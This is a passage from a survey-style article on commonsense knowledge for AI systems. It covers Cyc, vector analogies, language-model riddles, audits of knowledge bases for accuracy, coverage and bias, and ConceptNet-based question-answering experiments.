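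All six premises are defaults, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of them can go wrong even when the logic is perfect. They say Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole argument would hold only 37% of the time. Many steps are safer than that, such as inferring that someone's daughter is their child, but an argument that people can read and follow may still be unreliable.

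The argument for stated facts is strongest on repair. After a fire, an engineer can find the false statement and correct it, or add a missing one. This should prevent another fire, but only after one has already happened. The claim about speed is weaker because it rests on Lenat's description of his own product, Cyc, which has no public test results to support it.

Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc is often not broad, fluent or fast enough, so they propose a hybrid in which a language model drafts statements and Cyc checks them. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, it wrote the date as the thing that did the touching. They also suggest that each system could check the other, and that people should be suspicious when Cyc deduces something that has almost no examples in human writing. This suspicion would catch silly deductions, but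 it would also cast doubt on correct warnings about rare hazards.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also argues for explicit reasoning, but acknowledges that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp.

### Commands, analogies and vectors

In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, Summers-Stay (2018) gives the example of someone who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible but doesn't want it to drive at 125 miles an hour. The order can't include every limit the speaker has in mind, so the car has to know them already. Engineers also can't analyse every situation in advance. He concludes that the machine must analyse the safety of its own actions, which requires a rich model of the world and of what people want.

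He doubts that a purely deductive base can provide that model. If the base states that gasoline causes a fire hazard, a query about what gasoline has a tendency to do returns nothing unless somebody has written a rule connecting the two phrases. Deduction also can't extend a case by analogy. A boy who breaks a window with a baseball and is told "don't do that again" understands that he shouldn't throw a stick near a lamp either.

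Summers-Stay proposes representing concepts as vectors, as ConceptNet Numberbatch does, so that similar ideas lie close together. A relation between two concepts is then the displacement from one to the other, and a program can solve the analogy "A is to B as C is to D" by calculating D = B + C − A. It can also chain relations by adding displacements. For example, it could infer that a knife might affect a finger if the finger is on a cutting board and the knife is used on that board.

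Summers-Stay acknowledges that the vector for "safe" lies close to the one for "unsafe", because people use both words in similar contexts. He also reports that a common set of vectors failed to complete "blueberry is to blue jay as strawberry is to ..." with "cardinal", apparently because newspapers rarely mention that cardinals are red. The first failure is more serious, because a system that confuses the two words can't tell a warning from a recommendation. He suggests correcting it with lists of synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, so his proposal still needs some stated knowledge.

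### What language models change

Language models have weakened the old claim that common sense is too obvious to appear in text. Leora Morgenstern helped create a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, the program must decide whether "they" means the council or the demonstrators. The test's creators expected this to require real understanding. Morgenstern later told Communications of the ACM that word statistics had captured the information needed, although she didn't think the programs had common sense.

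A riddle that circulated in 2026 tests whether a model uses what it has absorbed: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers in which Gemini and DeepSeek recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking the need to bring the car.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a more careful experiment on seven models, using this score:

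s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. Six of the models favoured it for all six wordings of the riddle, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The lowest average, 2.2, means walking was about nine times as probable as the alternative. Across three similar scenarios, these six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

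The researchers then varied the distance. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but for a car wash the answer should be to drive at any distance. The models' scores nevertheless followed a curve of the same shape in both cases, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount for the car wash. The need to bring the car counted as one consideration among others, when it should have determined the answer.

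Whether a model uses a fact can depend on the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a prompt that made one model work through the problem in stages raised its score from 0% to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method scored 100% in a 10-line prompt but between 0% and 30% in a 60-line prompt like one a business might use. This fits Brachman and Levesque's argument, because the model could evidently use the fact in one setting but failed to in another. Household robot planners show a similar gap between recognising hazards and avoiding them. However, the prompt studies tested only one riddle, which newer models may have seen in training.

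Trained models handle many exceptions that nobody listed for them, so the qualification problem now applies less to them than to written lists, but it hasn't disappeared. *ProRAC* (2025) found that language models' mistakes about actions closely resemble the qualification, frame and ramification problems. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as the spoon moving with the cup. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a "prediction frame problem" for models that can't take in new symbols as they come up.

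Dreyfus was right that systems could do a lot without explicit rules. But he expected skill to come from having a body and coping with the world, and language models learned a great deal from text alone. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) is closer to his view. It argues that machines can overcome the frame and qualification problems by interacting with an environment and learning from trial and error. In a real kitchen, some of the errors would be the accidents that commonsense knowledge was supposed to prevent, so much of that learning would have to happen in simulation.

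In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus is unconvinced by the progress so far. He and his colleagues built a symbolic model of how people reason about containers from incomplete information, and he says he has yet to see anyone else tackle those problems. Marcus and Lenat's argument for inspectable reasoning still applies to better models, because the knowledge in those models is still implicit. Summers-Stay's doubts about deduction also seem sound, because language models now handle analogies that a deductive knowledge base would miss.

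### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What observers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification problem | Each new home reveals conditions that the written rules omit | Rules written for some homes work in very different ones without additions |
| Frame problem, in its broader form | Robots miss side effects of their own actions even when the relevant rule is in the base | Robots keep track of side effects as the number of objects and facts grows |
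| Dreyfus | Rules that work in a fixed setting fail when the setting is open-ended, and adding rules about relevance doesn't help | A purely rule-based robot copes with unfamiliar settings |
| Brachman and Levesque | Systems answer questions about a fact correctly but ignore it when they act, and adding more facts doesn't close the gap | Adding facts is enough to make behaviour sensible |
| Davis and Marcus | Early gains come quickly, and the remaining mistakes are mostly in rare situations | Mistakes in rare situations fall as fast as those in common ones |
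| Lenat and Marcus | A language model with an explicit reasoner makes fewer costly mistakes than the same model alone, and engineers can trace and correct those that remain | The reasoner makes no difference, or corrections cause new mistakes elsewhere |
| Summers-Stay | Systems that use similarity handle unfamiliar hazards better than purely deductive ones | Deductive systems do as well on hazards that nobody wrote rules for |

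## Audits of accuracy, coverage and bias

A knowledge base cannot prevent a mistake if the relevant rule is false or missing. Researchers have checked several knowledge bases for both problems, and for prejudice, mostly by sampling statements and paying people to judge them. Hwang and colleagues left Cyc out of the main comparison, partly because a commercial licence cost over $1 million.

### How many statements people accept

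Hwang and colleagues took 3,000 random triples each from ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020, the part of ConceptNet that deals with common sense rather than vocabulary, and TransOMCS. The 18.5 million triples in TransOMCS came from software that parsed sentences from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

Three crowdworkers who had passed a short test read each triple in plain English and rated it always or often true; sometimes or likely true; far-fetched or never true; or invalid because it made no sense. The first two ratings counted as acceptance, and the majority decided.

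| Base | Accepted | Rejected | No judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense part) | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

If the sample is representative, TransOMCS contains nearly 10 million triples that people would reject. The other three are much more accurate on average, but their accuracy varies by relation. In ATOMIC 2020, workers accepted 96.9% of the triples about what might hinder an event, 80.8% of those about what happens to PersonX, and only 75.4% of those about what things are made of. A robot would need this last kind to tell whether a pot is metal.

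West and colleagues used the same scale for ATOMIC-10x, the collection that GPT-3 generated. Their workers answered "How often does the assertion hold true?" for 3,000 of its triples and 1,000 from ATOMIC 2020. The critic model's mildest filter removed a fifth of ATOMIC-10x and raised acceptance by about ten points, to 88.4%. The strictest filter raised acceptance to 96.4%, but it also discarded about half of the triples that the mildest filter had kept.

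West and colleagues' workers accepted 86.8% of a sample from seven of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations. Hwang and colleagues' figures for those seven, weighted by size, average about 88%, so the two groups of workers nearly agreed. Hwang and colleagues' overall figure is higher, at 91.3%, because it includes the other 16 relations.

The rating scale is a bigger problem for safety. The instructions define "sometimes/likely" to include statements that are true only for some people, so a worker who follows them should accept that a pot is made of metal, even though many pots are glass or ceramic. A safety rule depends on the difference between "always" and "sometimes", but the published acceptance rates combine the two.

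### What the error rate means for a decision

Suppose that one statement in ten is wrong and that a system consults 20 statements before it acts. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 is wrong is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If a system used 20 statements for each decision and one in ten statements were wrong, each decision would involve two wrong statements on average. At the 2.7% rejection rate of the most strictly filtered version of ATOMIC-10x, 42% of decisions would still involve at least one wrong statement. For 95% of decisions to involve none, no more than about one statement in 390 could be wrong.

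Errors are independent if finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. That is doubtful here, because a system retrieves statements on the same subject, and a worker who misunderstood microwaves may have written several of the statements about them. The share of decisions affected could range from 10%, if every statement in those decisions were wrong, to 100%, if the errors were spread as evenly as possible.

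These audits do not measure how often a system acts wrongly. The planner may ignore a bad statement, and an audit tests only the first of the five conditions, that the fact is in the base. A random sample also gives every statement equal weight, whereas a kitchen robot would use a few statements constantly and most of them never. Two bases with the same accuracy could therefore lead to very different numbers of accidents.

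### Thirteen kinds of knowledge

Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy because nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare a knowledge base with. In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) compared the bases with each other instead. They surveyed 20 sources and sorted the relations by hand into 13 groups, which they call dimensions. The table gives an example of each dimension and its number of statements in the English part of ConceptNet and in ATOMIC.

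| Dimension | Example | ConceptNet | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "foodie" comes from "food" | 704,000 | |
| Similarity | food and "dish" are synonyms | 255,000 | |
| Distinctness | food is distinct from drink | 22,000 | |
| Taxonomic | comfort food is a kind of food | 244,000 | |
| Part-whole | a sunroof is part of a car | 19,000 | |
| Spatial | food is in the pantry | 28,000 | |
| Creation | baking creates a cake | 300 | |
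| Utility | food is used for nourishment | 69,000 | |
| Desire or goal | people don't want food poisoning | 20,000 | 244,000 |
| Quality | ice is cold | 9,000 | 143,000 |
| Comparative | home cooking is healthier than fast food | | |
| Temporal | food can cause indigestion | 71,000 | 346,000 |
| Other relations | food is related to refrigerators | 1,969,000 | |

More than half of these ConceptNet statements are in the last group, which mostly records that two things are somehow related. Utility, desires, qualities and temporal knowledge (which includes causes and effects) are probably the most useful for planning an action, but together they make up only about 5% of the statements. ATOMIC covers only three of those four, but in depth. Only WebChild has explicit comparisons, such as one thing being larger than another.

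Ilievski and colleagues also measured how often two sources contain the same statement, by dividing the number of shared statements by the number found in either source. Among ConceptNet, WordNet, Roget's Thesaurus and the commonsense part of the public database Wikidata, the overlap ranged from 0.02% to 3.93%. It was highest for categories and synonyms. ConceptNet and WordNet shared 15% of their statements about categories, presumably because ConceptNet had imported many of them from WordNet. But ConceptNet and Wikidata shared only 14 statements about what things are used for, and none about their qualities.

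The true overlap must be higher, because the comparison matched labels and would treat "go rotten" and "spoil" as different. The result still suggests that each source has captured only a small part of commonsense knowledge. Hwang and colleagues also found little overlap between ATOMIC and ConceptNet, which contained only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples. Merging bases therefore adds a lot of knowledge, but the low overlap also implies that the merged base will still have large gaps. Neither study measured the share of everyday situations that a base covers, which is what matters for a robot.

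### Missing negative statements

None of the 13 dimensions is specifically for things that are false or that people shouldn't do. Ilievski and colleagues group the few negative relations with their positive counterparts, reasoning that both concern the same type of knowledge. But a planner that treats a prohibition as a positive statement will do what is prohibited.

*UnCommonSense* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) reports that ConceptNet has six negative relations, which account for less than 2% of its statements. Many of these negative statements are useless, such as one saying that an envelope is not alive. Quasimodo has about 350,000 negative statements, roughly a tenth of its total, but some are absurd, such as one saying that elephants can't quit smoking.

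Most of ConceptNet's negative statements concern what people don't want. Shen and Kejriwal counted 4,263 NotDesires triples in their sample of 4 million, compared with 519 about what things are not used for. When they represented the triples as vectors, those for Desires and NotDesires overlapped almost completely, because people want and don't want the same sorts of things. A classifier trained to tell the two apart was right 76% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. A system that uses only the vectors could therefore easily mistake something people don't want for something they do.

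Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any statement missing from its knowledge base as false. This works for a railway timetable, but commonsense knowledge bases have many gaps. Arnaout and colleagues note, for example, that Ascent lacks the statement that elephants have eyes. Users of these bases therefore normally make the open-world assumption, which treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false.

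Their method makes the closed-world assumption only among similar things. For elephants, it works roughly like this:

1. It finds comparable concepts, such as tigers, lions and horses, that are close to "elephant" in a vector space and share a category with it.
2. It collects everything the base records about those animals but not about elephants, such as that they can jump, eat grass or are big.
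3. It removes candidates that closely match something already recorded about elephants. "Is a big animal" goes because elephants are listed as the largest land animal.
4. It hides the subject of each remaining statement and has the language model BERT guess it. "Elephants" is among BERT's top 100 guesses for what eats grass, so that candidate goes too.
5. It drops vague claims that apply to too many concepts, such as "is amazing", and ranks the rest by the share of comparable concepts for which they hold.

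Arnaout and colleagues' method gives "elephants cannot jump" the top score of 3/3 because all three comparison animals, tigers, horses and lions, can jump or leap. They used the method to release more than 6 million negative statements about 8,000 concepts. They report improvements of up to 18% in informativeness and 17% in recall over the best earlier method.

The same reasoning might infer that metal bowls can't go in the microwave if a knowledge base recorded that glass, ceramic and plastic bowls can but had no such statement for metal ones. It might also rule out a safe dish that nobody had described, so someone would have to check. Arnaout and colleagues tested their negative statements on trivia, gaps in a knowledge base and multiple-choice questions, none of which would show whether the statements help with hazards.

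Negative knowledge can cover what an elephant can't do or what a robot shouldn't do. *NegatER* (2020) is closer to the second, because it defines negative knowledge as false or unworkable statements that are useful for a particular task or goal, such as a triple that makes dropping the mug a step in making coffee. NegatER generates candidates by replacing part of a true triple with a similar phrase, then uses a language model trained on the knowledge base to rank them by how likely they are to be false. Arnaout and colleagues object that similarity alone produces silly replacements. From the statement that a horse is an expensive pet, it could suggest that horse riding is not an expensive pet.

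### No large base about physical safety

Mei, Kabir and colleagues observed in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (2022) that existing commonsense knowledge bases did not emphasise human safety. They were worried about advice that sounds harmless to a reader who doesn't know the danger, such as pouring water on a grease fire. A filter that looks for violent words will catch "punch his face" but miss the advice about the fire.

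Mei and colleagues divide unsafe advice into three overlapping types. Some comes from missing knowledge, as when a system recommends almond milk to someone with a nut allergy. Some combines things that are dangerous together, such as cleaning a stain with bleach and then rubbing alcohol, which produces chloroform. Some is false, such as the claim that people should hold down someone who is having a seizure. They propose a knowledge base that would link actions to their physical effects, label them safe or unsafe, and record dangerous combinations. Recording combinations is especially important because a list of safe actions would not show which ones are dangerous together.

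They also encouraged researchers to extend SafeText, a dataset by Sharon Levy and colleagues that pairs everyday scenarios with safe and unsafe advice. It is useful for testing a model, but a planner can't use it as a set of general rules.

The gap has only partly closed since then. Wu and colleagues' kitchen knowledge base focuses on physical safety, but it is tiny. No general base of household hazards close to ConceptNet's size appears to be in common use. A few thousand well-checked rules about fire, poison, blades and falls could prevent more accidents than millions of statements about other subjects, so size may not be the right goal.

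### Prejudice stored as common sense

*Lawyers are Dishonest?*, by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues (2021), is the best-known audit of bias. They used more than 300 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions to collect statements about people from ConceptNet and GenericsKB. Automatic classifiers then labelled each statement positive, neutral or negative, one for sentiment and another for regard, meaning whether the statement makes a group look good or bad.

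Mehrabi and colleagues found two kinds of harm in both ConceptNet and GenericsKB. Overgeneralisation occurs when a favourable or unfavourable judgement is attached to a whole group. Disparity occurs when some groups get many more statements, or much worse ones, than others. According to the University of Southern California's summary of the work, 3.4% of statements in ConceptNet and 38.6% in GenericsKB were biased.

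The second figure is startling but should be read with care, because the classifiers measure tone rather than truth, so a sentence praising nurses also counts as an overgeneralisation. GenericsKB also contains full sentences, which probably give a classifier more emotional language to detect than short triples do. The unequal treatment of groups is more troubling, since a household robot using such a knowledge base could treat some visitors as more suspicious than others.

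Mehrabi and colleagues also found similar harms from bias in the output of two systems built on ConceptNet, COMET and a program that writes stories. When they retrained COMET without the statements their classifiers had flagged, its output became less biased but lower in quality, evidently because some of the deleted statements were useful.

Developers made some effort to keep prejudiced and harmful statements out of the newer collections. Hwang and colleagues had workers remove prejudiced descriptions of people from some of the ConceptNet triples they imported into ATOMIC 2020. West and colleagues inspected 100 of GPT-3's 6.46 million statements and found nothing seriously harmful apart from one with adult content, but that is a small sample. Even if 3% of the statements (about 194,000) were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

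### How much common sense people share

All these audits use people's judgements as the standard, and people disagree. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 for Hwang and colleagues' raters and 0.41 for West and colleagues', both usually called moderate agreement.

Majority voting hides much of this disagreement. If a share *a* of people would accept a statement, the probability that at least two of three random raters accept it is 3*a*² − 2*a*³. When *a* is 70%, this probability is 78%, so a statement that three in ten people reject will usually be recorded as accepted, with no indication that it is disputed.

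In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) tested how widely people share common-sense beliefs. They had 2,046 people judge 4,407 claims and predict what others would say. A claim scored highly if people agreed about it and knew that others agreed. The highest-scoring claims were mostly plainly worded, factual statements about the physical world.

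Whiting and Watts measured what a whole group shares by finding the largest fraction *q* of the claims on which a fraction *p* of the people all agreed. As *p* grows, *q* shrinks or stays the same, because each extra person may disagree about something. They found that *q* shrinks quickly, and that only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims. Skill at reading others affected how well someone's judgements matched other people's, but age and gender made little difference.

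This is a bigger problem for collections of manners than for safety rules, because people tend to agree on plain physical claims such as "metal can spark in a microwave."

*Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) applied the same approach to language models. Most of the models scored below the median person when treated as individual survey respondents. When the researchers used models to simulate a whole population, the simulated agreement correlated only modestly with that of real people. Smaller open models did better than larger commercial ones, which is surprising if the test measures knowledge. But a model scores higher by agreeing with most people, so it loses points when it is right and they are wrong. The models tested are also older than those in use in 2026.

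### Collections for different cultures

Some disagreement about common sense follows cultural lines, and Tuan-Phong Nguyen and colleagues, from the Ascent project, have built two collections that try to record it. CANDLE (2023) extracts statements about nationalities, regions, religions and occupations from web pages, covering subjects such as food, clothing and rituals. It has 1.1 million statements in about 60,000 clusters. For MANGO (2024), they prompted GPT-3.5 instead and obtained 167,000 statements about 30,000 concepts and 11,000 cultures. Human judges preferred a chatbot's replies in intercultural conversations when the chatbot was given statements from MANGO, even though much of this information was presumably in the underlying model already.

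CultureBank, by Weiyan Shi and colleagues (2024), draws on what TikTok and Reddit users say about their own and other cultures. It has about 12,000 entries from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. It also records how much the commenters agreed, which most older knowledge bases leave out. However, the commenters are hardly a representative sample of any country.

These collections could stop a robot from treating one country's manners as universal, but their entries say "people from this country do that", and stereotypes take the same form. Mehrabi and colleagues' classifiers would probably flag many of the entries. A robot would also have to decide whose customs apply in a particular home. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a family wants visitors to take off their shoes, so the robot would often do better to ask them.

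## Question-answering experiments on whether models use the knowledge

A knowledge-base statement that passes an audit has no effect unless a system uses it. Question-answering experiments can test this cleanly, although answering questions is not the same as behaviour. Researchers can give a language model the same questions with and without a knowledge base, and they can damage the knowledge base to see whether the answers get worse.

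Most of these experiments use ConceptNet and two sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions with five options each. One asks where adults use glue sticks, and the right answer is an office rather than a classroom or a desk drawer. OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions about elementary science, with four options each. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use models such as BERT and GPT-3. These models are badly outdated as of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, although the experimental designs are still useful.

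### How a model uses ConceptNet to choose an answer

An early system of this kind appears in *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It processes each possible answer separately:

1. It matches words in the question and answer to ConceptNet's concepts. For "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", simple matching finds "watch tv" and "pain", but also "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which could be a verb.
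2. It searches ConceptNet for paths of up to three links between the question's concepts and the answer's. These paths form a small subgraph.
3. It estimates how plausible each triple on a path is, multiplies the estimates together and drops the paths with low products.
4. A graph neural network adjusts each concept's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Further layers then combine the paths into one vector, with larger weights on some paths than on others.
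5. The system combines this vector with the language model's representation of the question and answer, and calculates a score between 0 and 1.

The system chooses the answer with the highest score. Lin and colleagues also present the weights on the paths as a readable explanation of that choice.

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, connected the text and the graph more closely. Their system adds the question and answer to the subgraph as an extra node, with links to the concepts they mention. The language model rates how relevant each concept is, and the system keeps the top 200. After five rounds of updates, it calculates

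p(a | q) ∝ exp(f(z, z′, g))

p(a | q) is the probability that a is the right answer to question q. z is the language model's vector for the question and answer, z′ is the extra node's final vector, and g summarises the subgraph. A small trained network, f, turns these three into a score.

### How much the graph added

Yasunaga and colleagues compared several graph methods added to RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. For the results in the last column, the model also received relevant science facts as text.

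| System | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with science facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 68.7% | 64.8% | 78.4% |
| with RGCN, an older graph network | 68.4% | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| with KagNet | 69.0% | | |
| with MHGRN, from 2020 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 80.6% |
| with QA-GNN | 73.4% | 67.8% | 82.8% |

QA-GNN gained 4.7 points on CommonsenseQA. Its three-point gain on OpenBookQA is less certain, because scores there varied by two or three points between training runs. RGCN used the same knowledge base, ConceptNet, but scored lower than a model without a graph. How a system uses a knowledge base can therefore matter more than what the knowledge base contains.

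Adding a knowledge graph also helped much less when the language model was better. Lin and colleagues had found that KagNet raised BERT-Large's accuracy from 55.8% to 57.2%, but it added only 0.3 points to RoBERTa's. Replacing BERT-Large with RoBERTa added nearly 13 points without any graph. On the official CommonsenseQA test, QA-GNN scored 76.1% with ConceptNet, while UnifiedQA, a model about 30 times its size, scored 79.1% without it.

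One result that favours the graph concerns negation, which is relevant to safety because prohibitions are negative statements. On questions containing words such as "not", RoBERTa scored 54.2% alone and 58.8% with QA-GNN, while adding KagNet made no difference. When asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, RoBERTa still chose "hair brush", while QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply". QA-GNN failed on an example with a double negative.

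### Corrupting the graph

If a model depends on facts such as (child, AtLocation, classroom), it should do worse when those facts become nonsense. To test this, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained models with the real ConceptNet, froze them, corrupted the graph and tested them again (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*). They used a small version of BERT with two graph methods, which gave similar results. The table shows the results for one of them, MHGRN.

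| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, in a model trained without one | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edges moved to unconnected concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to preserve accuracy | 55.5% | 67.7% |

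On OpenBookQA, corrupting the graph hardly affected the model's accuracy. With only ten edges left in the entire graph, the model kept nearly all of its six-point advantage over the model trained without a graph, so facts retrieved during the test can't explain that advantage. When Raman and colleagues replaced the subgraph's vector with zeros, the model still scored 66.4%. Training with a graph may have improved the rest of the model, or the model trained without one may have been a weak baseline, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

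On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple corruption removed the whole gain, including the swaps, which changed only the labels on the connections. The model therefore did use the labels on these questions. This is hard to reconcile with Raman and colleagues' general claim that extensive corruption has "little to no effect on performance".

Their argument depends more on the last row. They trained a program to choose a new relation for each edge, rewarding it when the model's answers stayed close to the correct ones. About half of the gain remained, even though an automatic measure of the triples' plausibility fell from 0.94 to 0.31. So a graph does not have to make sense to people to help a model. But the program was trained to find changes that did little harm to this particular model's answers, and ordinary mistakes in a knowledge base are not selected that way.

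Ordinary mistakes are also much rarer than the errors introduced in the experiment. With implausible replacements, the gain on CommonsenseQA disappeared once the researchers had altered about 60% of the edges, whereas workers in Hwang and colleagues' study rejected only 7.5% of the ConceptNet commonsense triples they saw. The experiment therefore tests whether a model depends on the graph's meaning, but it is a much poorer guide to the damage that realistic errors would do.

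Raman and colleagues also had three people rate MHGRN's explanations on scales from 0 to 1. For 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, they rated the path with the highest weight for each answer option. For CommonsenseQA with the original graph, the paths averaged 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 for relevance to the question and answer. Paths from the corrupted graph scored about the same, at 0.35 and 0.12. The raters agreed only slightly, so the small differences mean little, but the low scores are a problem for anyone hoping to audit such a system. Attaching a neural network to a readable graph doesn't provide the inspectable reasoning that Lenat and Marcus wanted, because the path it displays may not be a reason for its answer.

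### Counting links instead of reasoning

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated what the elaborate graph networks were doing. They first used a technique that prunes the parts of a network its accuracy doesn't depend on. The concepts' initial vectors were dispensable, but the information about relation types was hard to remove.

They then built a much simpler replacement. A tiny network gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based on its relation and on whether its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. The system adds these numbers up along the links for two rounds, and the total that reaches the question's node is the graph score. The final calculation is

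score = text score + graph score

The graph part has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN. It has no vectors for concepts, so it can't tell a knife from a pillow if the two have the same pattern of links.

This counter scored 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, about a point more than QA-GNN. It beat QA-GNN by larger margins on OpenBookQA, where it scored 70.3%, or 86.7% with the science facts. An even simpler version, which counted how often each type of edge occurred and fed the totals to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA.

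Counting alone can produce QA-GNN's benchmark gain, so the gain isn't evidence of multi-step reasoning, though QA-GNN may still do more than count. ConceptNet still matters, because the counts come from its edges and the counter beats RoBERTa alone by nearly six points. Each edge seems to serve as evidence that a question and an answer belong together. Such evidence can pick the most likely of five answers, but relying on it in a kitchen is risky. A steel pan may have many links to soup, food and heating, none of which shows that it is safe in a microwave.

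CommonsenseQA also favours ConceptNet, because its creators built the questions from ConceptNet's concepts and relations. This largely meets the first of the five conditions, that the fact is in the base, before the test begins. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that such matched pairs tend to show considerable gains, which shrink when the questions and the base come from different domains. A household robot's tasks are not matched to a knowledge base in this way.

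### Letting a language model write the facts

Liu and colleagues' alternative was to do without a base. They showed GPT-3 five examples of questions with helpful background statements, then had it write up to 20 statements for each new question. A second model answered the question once without help and once with each statement, and the system kept the answer with the highest probability:

â = arg maxₐ maxₘ p(a | kₘ, q)

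kₘ is the m-th statement, k₀ stands for no statement, and â is the chosen answer. In one example, a model accepted the claim that golfers try to get a higher point total than others, but rejected it when given the statement "The player with the lowest score wins".

The statements helped most when the second model had not been trained on the task. They raised the accuracy of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 64.1% to 72.5% on NumerSense, a test of everyday numbers such as how many legs a bird has. For a version of T5 that had already been trained on CommonsenseQA, the statements raised accuracy on that test only from 85.2% to 85.3%, while random sentences raised it to 85.4%.

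Random sentences hurt untrained T5 far more, cutting its CommonsenseQA score to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Giving it GPT-3's bare answers instead of background statements raised the score to 51.8%, more than the statements did. On that test, some of the statements' benefit may therefore have come from hints about the answer rather than from general knowledge. On NumerSense, however, the statements did better than the bare answers.

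QASC is a set of school science questions, each supplied with the two facts its creators used to write it. On the development questions, T5 without fine-tuning scored 48.2% alone, 58.3% when given GPT-3's statements and 76.9% when given the two original facts. But sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and GenericsKB improved NumerSense scores by only about one point. These results suggest that finding the right statement was a bigger obstacle than using it, which is close to what Bar-Hillel suspected in 1958.

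Generated statements can also be false. Two experts examined statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They judged 83% factually correct and 13% harmful. The system has no separate check for truth, so a false statement can determine the answer if it makes the second model confident enough.

### Tests with newer models

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) applies the same kind of test to a newer method, KnowGPT, which adds knowledge from ConceptNet to a language model's prompt. It compares KnowGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a graph, both old by 2026 standards, and with older graph systems such as QA-GNN. The test again pairs ConceptNet with CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from it, so a gain would be weak evidence about questions from other sources.

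Other recent experiments add different kinds of structured knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about everyday facts. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) found that a knowledge graph made models, especially smaller ones, more robust to inaccurate documents. In *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (2025), adding 30 false or irrelevant paths to the retrieved facts lowered scores on complex factual questions by just over 2%. The harm was clearer in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), where triples about word senses and named entities consistently made small language models worse at completing stories.

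Supplying more triples may make no difference. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), models scored 73.7% with 25 triples and 73.0% with 50 on the 77 questions common to both tests. The overall scores were further apart, at 73.7% and 64.9%, because the 25-triple test contained easier questions. With so few shared questions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

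Some reported gains may also come from how researchers tune the models they compare. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) re-examined claims that models improve when given a diagram of each sentence's meaning. When they tuned all the models by the same procedure, those given only text did at least as well. These diagrams contain no outside facts, but uneven tuning could also distort comparisons involving ConceptNet.

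In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) had models write their own statements of everyday knowledge and use them to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For example, a woman with a big grin has probably not been shot, because people who have been shot tend to show distress. On a set of questions based on photo captions, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.9% when its statements were added, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 76.8% to 79.2%. An automatic judge rated 44% of Llama's statements as good enough, compared with 64% of gpt-oss's. The statements may not account for the whole change in accuracy, because the prompts also differed in other ways, such as asking for an explanation only when no statement was added.

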